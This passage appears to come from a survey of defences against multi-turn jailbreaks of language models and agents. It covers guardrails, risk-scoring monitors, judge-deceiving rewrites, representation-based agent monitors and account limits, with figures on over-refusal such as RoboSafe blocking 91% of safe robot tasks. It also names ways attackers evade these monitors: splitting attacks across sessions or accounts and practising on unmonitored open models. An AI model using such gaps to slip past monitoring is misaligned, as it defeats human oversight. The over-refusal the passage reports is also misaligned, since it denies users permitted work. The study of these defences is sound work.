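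The guardrail's makers had to build its training data themselves. An automated attacker with 348 harmful goals produced 756 unsafe dialogues with GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which human annotators then labelled. The makers added 2,000 harmless dialogues from an existing collection and 1,728 altered copies, for a total of 4,484 dialogues. In some copies, they replaced an unsafe reply with a safe one and relabelled the assistant's side as safe, so that the guardrail would not penalise an assistant for responding well to an attacker.

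*LLaVAShield* reports that the guardrail clearly outperforms general vision-language models and existing moderation tools, but the data leave some doubt about how it would treat real users. The harmless dialogues and the attacks come from different sources, so the guardrail may partly have learned to tell the sources apart. The test set also has only 330 dialogues, too few to measure a low false-alarm rate precisely.

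### Checking the conversation without training

THRD combines three checks by an ordinary language model. One scores the latest message from 1 to 5 for risk (R). Another reads the conversation and decides whether it is heading towards harm. The last decides whether the assistant's previous reply might help an attacker later. The conclusions about the conversation and the previous reply form a number Ω, which is zero if neither check found a problem. The total risk is

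F = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) × Ω

The term in brackets is 1 when the latest message looks harmless (R = 1) and 0 when it looks plainly harmful (R = 5), so the history counts most when the latest message shows little sign of harm. THRD adds a penalty if F has not fallen over three turns. The model answers normally up to F = 2.0, answers under extra safety instructions up to 3.5, and refuses above that.

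For example, a message with R = 3 and a clean history has F = 3, so the user gets a cautious answer. If earlier turns looked suspicious and Ω = 2, the same message has F = 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4, and the model refuses.

On HarmBench requests, the defence THRD lowered the success rate of the X-Teaming attack from 100% to 4.0% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 86.7% to 1.6% on Llama-3-8B. Two defences for single messages, applied separately at each turn, left it at 63.5% and 86.2% on Qwen. Removing THRD's check on the conversation raised the rate on Llama from 1.6% to 26.1%. The order of the turns mattered much less, since shuffling the history raised the success rate of another attack only from 0.7% to 1.3% on Qwen. Ma and colleagues did not test attackers who had adapted to THRD.

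With THRD, Qwen refused 12.4% of a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, compared with 9.6% without it. Llama refused 18.8% with THRD and 16.0% without it. These are single questions, so the results don't measure false refusals in a conversation. THRD's checks take 15 to 22 seconds per turn on one graphics card, and most of that time goes to the check that reads the whole history.

Reading the history doesn't guarantee a better defence. In Gong and colleagues' comparison, two detectors that track risk across turns, Neural Barrier Function and Temporal Context Awareness, left the average attack success rate at 50.2% and 54.2%. All three guardrails that check messages one at a time brought it lower.

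### Choosing the turn to block

TurnGate, a defence that Wei and colleagues used in their experiments, reads the conversation so far at each turn and decides whether to pass or block. It learns when to block, because blocking too late lets the attack succeed and blocking too early refuses an opening that a harmless user might also have written.

Its scoring compares t\*, the first turn at which harm becomes possible, with t̂, the turn of the first block. Ideally, t̂ = t\*. In a harmless conversation t\* = ∞, so any block is a mistake. For harmful conversations, the strictest of the three scores gives no credit for a block before t\*, while the others give partial credit depending on how close the block came. A plain attack success rate doesn't penalise early or unnecessary blocks, so a defence that refused every conversation at the first turn would have a rate of zero.

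*ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a chat model to make a similar decision itself. Before each reply, the model writes an assessment of what the user really wants and commits to complying or refusing. One version rewards the model when its decision matches whether the conversation is actually harmful, so the model also loses reward for refusing unnecessarily. Another version lets the model redirect the user towards something safe.

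### Misleading the attacker's judge

Most automated attacks rely on a judge's scores, and D-Judge exploits this. A small language model rewrites every reply so that it sounds more harmful to a judge but keeps the same meaning. This inflates the attack's estimate of its progress, so it may stop before it has succeeded. A separate check rejects any rewrite that changes the meaning.

D-Judge lowered the average success rate of the five attacks from 58.3% to 8.6%. Gong and colleagues scored the replies before rewriting, so the misleading wording doesn't affect the result. X-Teaming held up best, with its success rate falling from 73.0% to 17.0%.

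Some of this protection depends on the attacker stopping once its judge reports a complete success. When X-Teaming continued past that point, its success rate rose from 17.0% to 30.8%. The effect also varies with the judge. In a separate test with a different scoring scale, X-Teaming's success rate under D-Judge was 6.4% with GPT-4o as the judge and 34.8% with GPT-5.4. A person reading the replies would be harder to mislead than a model. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that D-Judge is also unlikely to help if the attacker has already found working messages on another model.

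D-Judge never refuses a request, but it changes every reply ordinary users receive. The average score on a test of general chat ability fell from 8.99 to 8.34 out of 10, and the writing score fell from 9.65 to 8.25. These scores may exaggerate the loss, because a language model gave them and D-Judge is designed to mislead such models. Scores on a test of precise instruction-following hardly changed. Rewriting takes 5.4 milliseconds per token and an average of 1.5 tries in ordinary use, or about three seconds for a 400-token reply. Users would also read answers written to sound more dangerous than they are, and a customer's own filter might block those answers.

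### Monitoring what an agent does

Agents give a monitor more to examine than text, but rules that check one action at a time can miss an attack whose steps are all permitted. DART, from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, adds up small signs of risk instead. (This is a different group from the Wang and colleagues who tested guardrails for robots.)

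Let zₜ be the agent's internal representation after it has read its t-th piece of new material, such as a user message or a tool result. Let z₀ be its representation of the system prompt, and let u be a direction that separates harmful from harmless behaviour. The risk added at step t is (zₜ − zₜ₋₁) · u, and the steps sum to

Aₜ = (zₜ − z₀) · u

DART raises an alarm when Aₜ exceeds a threshold. It then adds a reminder that points to the step that contributed most, and the agent continues.

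Simple addition is a problem in long sessions because ordinary tool use also moves the representation a little at each step, and these small movements can add up to more than the movement the attack causes. Wang and colleagues therefore remove from u the average movement in harmless sessions and the main directions in which harmless sessions vary. On the ASEval benchmark, which hides one or two harmful instructions in otherwise harmless sessions, this raised the share of attacks that DART caught from 7–40%, depending on the model, to 60–85%.

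DART lowered the average attack success rate on six models from 97% to 52% on ASEval, with no false alarms. On MT-AgentRisk, where every turn advances the harm, the rate fell from 84% to 25%. DART raised an alarm on every attack there, so the remaining attacks succeeded because agents continued despite the reminder. It also raised false alarms in 12% of harmless sessions on average, and agents refused 15% of harmless tasks, up from 7%. DART adds at most 0.56 seconds to each step. It needs access to the model's internal states, which customers of closed models don't have.

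*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReDiR, which adds a component to the model. Before the agent chooses each action, this component condenses the whole session into eight vectors that steer the model. In training, ReDiR records the model's refusal of a harmful task stated plainly in one message, and the component learns to produce the same refusal when the task is split over several turns.

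After training on 55 file-handling tasks, ReDiR lowered attack success rates on MT-AgentRisk from 48.2–65.8% to 0–7.9% across three models. The tests included tasks with tools absent from the training. These results aren't comparable with DART's, because Dai and colleagues counted only attacks that completed the harmful task, while DART's figures include every session that didn't end in a refusal. ReDiR helped much less against prompt injection, a different threat, lowering the success rate on Qwen3.5-9B from 20.7% to 13.1%. In the same test, performance on harmless tasks was 88.7% with ReDiR and 83.5% without it.

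Both defences assume that the whole attack takes place in one session. To detect attacks split across sessions, like those in DecompBench, a monitor would have to connect the sessions through the files and accounts that the agent changed.

### Guardrails for robots

The drawbacks of caution are clearest in tests with robots. Wang and colleagues tested six guardrails on a simulated household robot controlled by GPT-4o, giving it jailbreak instructions and 300 safe ones.

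| Guardrail | What it checks | Harmful outcomes under attack | Safe instructions blocked | Safe tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 47.7% | 0% | 64.8% |
| AgentSpec | Each action, by fixed rules | 35.6% | 3.4% | 63.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | The plan, text only | 21.2% | 21.7% | 53.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | The plan and a camera image | 34.1% | 11.7% | 57.9% |
| RoboSafe | Each action, with a language model | 5.8% | 91.0% | 11.3% |

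RoboSafe is the safest defence, but it blocks nearly all ordinary work. Llama Guard 3 Vision did better when it checked the instruction before the robot had made a plan. In that setup, 20.1% of outcomes were harmful, and it blocked only 2.7% of safe instructions.

Adding the camera image made Llama Guard 3 Vision worse at stopping attacks at both stages, though it also blocked fewer safe instructions. Wang and colleagues suggest that a picture of an ordinary kitchen or bedroom dilutes the signs of harm in the text. Such dilution would also be a concern for guardrails that read long conversations full of harmless pictures. None of these tests involved a gradual attack.

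### Limits on retries and accounts

If a defence refuses only the current message, the attacker loses one query and can try again. THRD makes retrying harder by refusing every message in a conversation after the first refusal. Without this rule, X-Teaming's success rate on Llama-3-8B rose from 1.6% to 5.2%. An attacker can still open a new conversation.

Providers can also count flags against an account and, for example, suspend it after five. An attacker who pursues ten requests with an attack like MAPA sends about 170 queries. If each query has a 5% chance of being flagged (d = 5%), the attacker has a 93% chance of being suspended. A harmless user who sends 1,000 messages, with a false-flag rate of 0.1%, has a 0.4% chance of being suspended. If one flag were enough for suspension, that user's chance would be 63%.

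This scheme's weakness is again that it assumes independence. False flags probably cluster on people whose work involves sensitive subjects, such as nurses, novelists and security researchers. If 1% of a researcher's 1,000 messages are falsely flagged, the researcher has a 97% chance of being suspended, which is higher than the attacker's. Attackers can also spread their queries over several accounts or practise on an open model that no provider monitors.

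### False refusals in long conversations

Real conversations are much harder to screen than the clean examples many tests use. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* tested a detector that uses a model's internal response to the user's messages. With a threshold chosen on artificial harmless chats, the detector wrongly flagged 9% of those chats and 91% of 2,000 real ones. With a threshold that allowed false alarms on 10% of the real conversations, its best version still caught only about half of the jailbreaks written by people. Some detectors also work less well in long conversations because harmless turns dilute the signal from a harmful one.

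False alarms would mostly affect people who hold long conversations. A monitor that checks each exchange has more chances to raise one, and under THRD's rule a single false alarm late in a long piece of work blocks the rest of it. Ma and colleagues accept that the rule may be too conservative for general use and suggest a way to recover from a refusal.

A defender could raise the threshold for a flag as conversations get longer. To flag only 1% of harmless 50-exchange conversations, a monitor needs a false-flag rate of about 0.02% per exchange. A threshold that strict would also miss more attacks, so the defender would lose part of the advantage of having more chances to detect a long attack.
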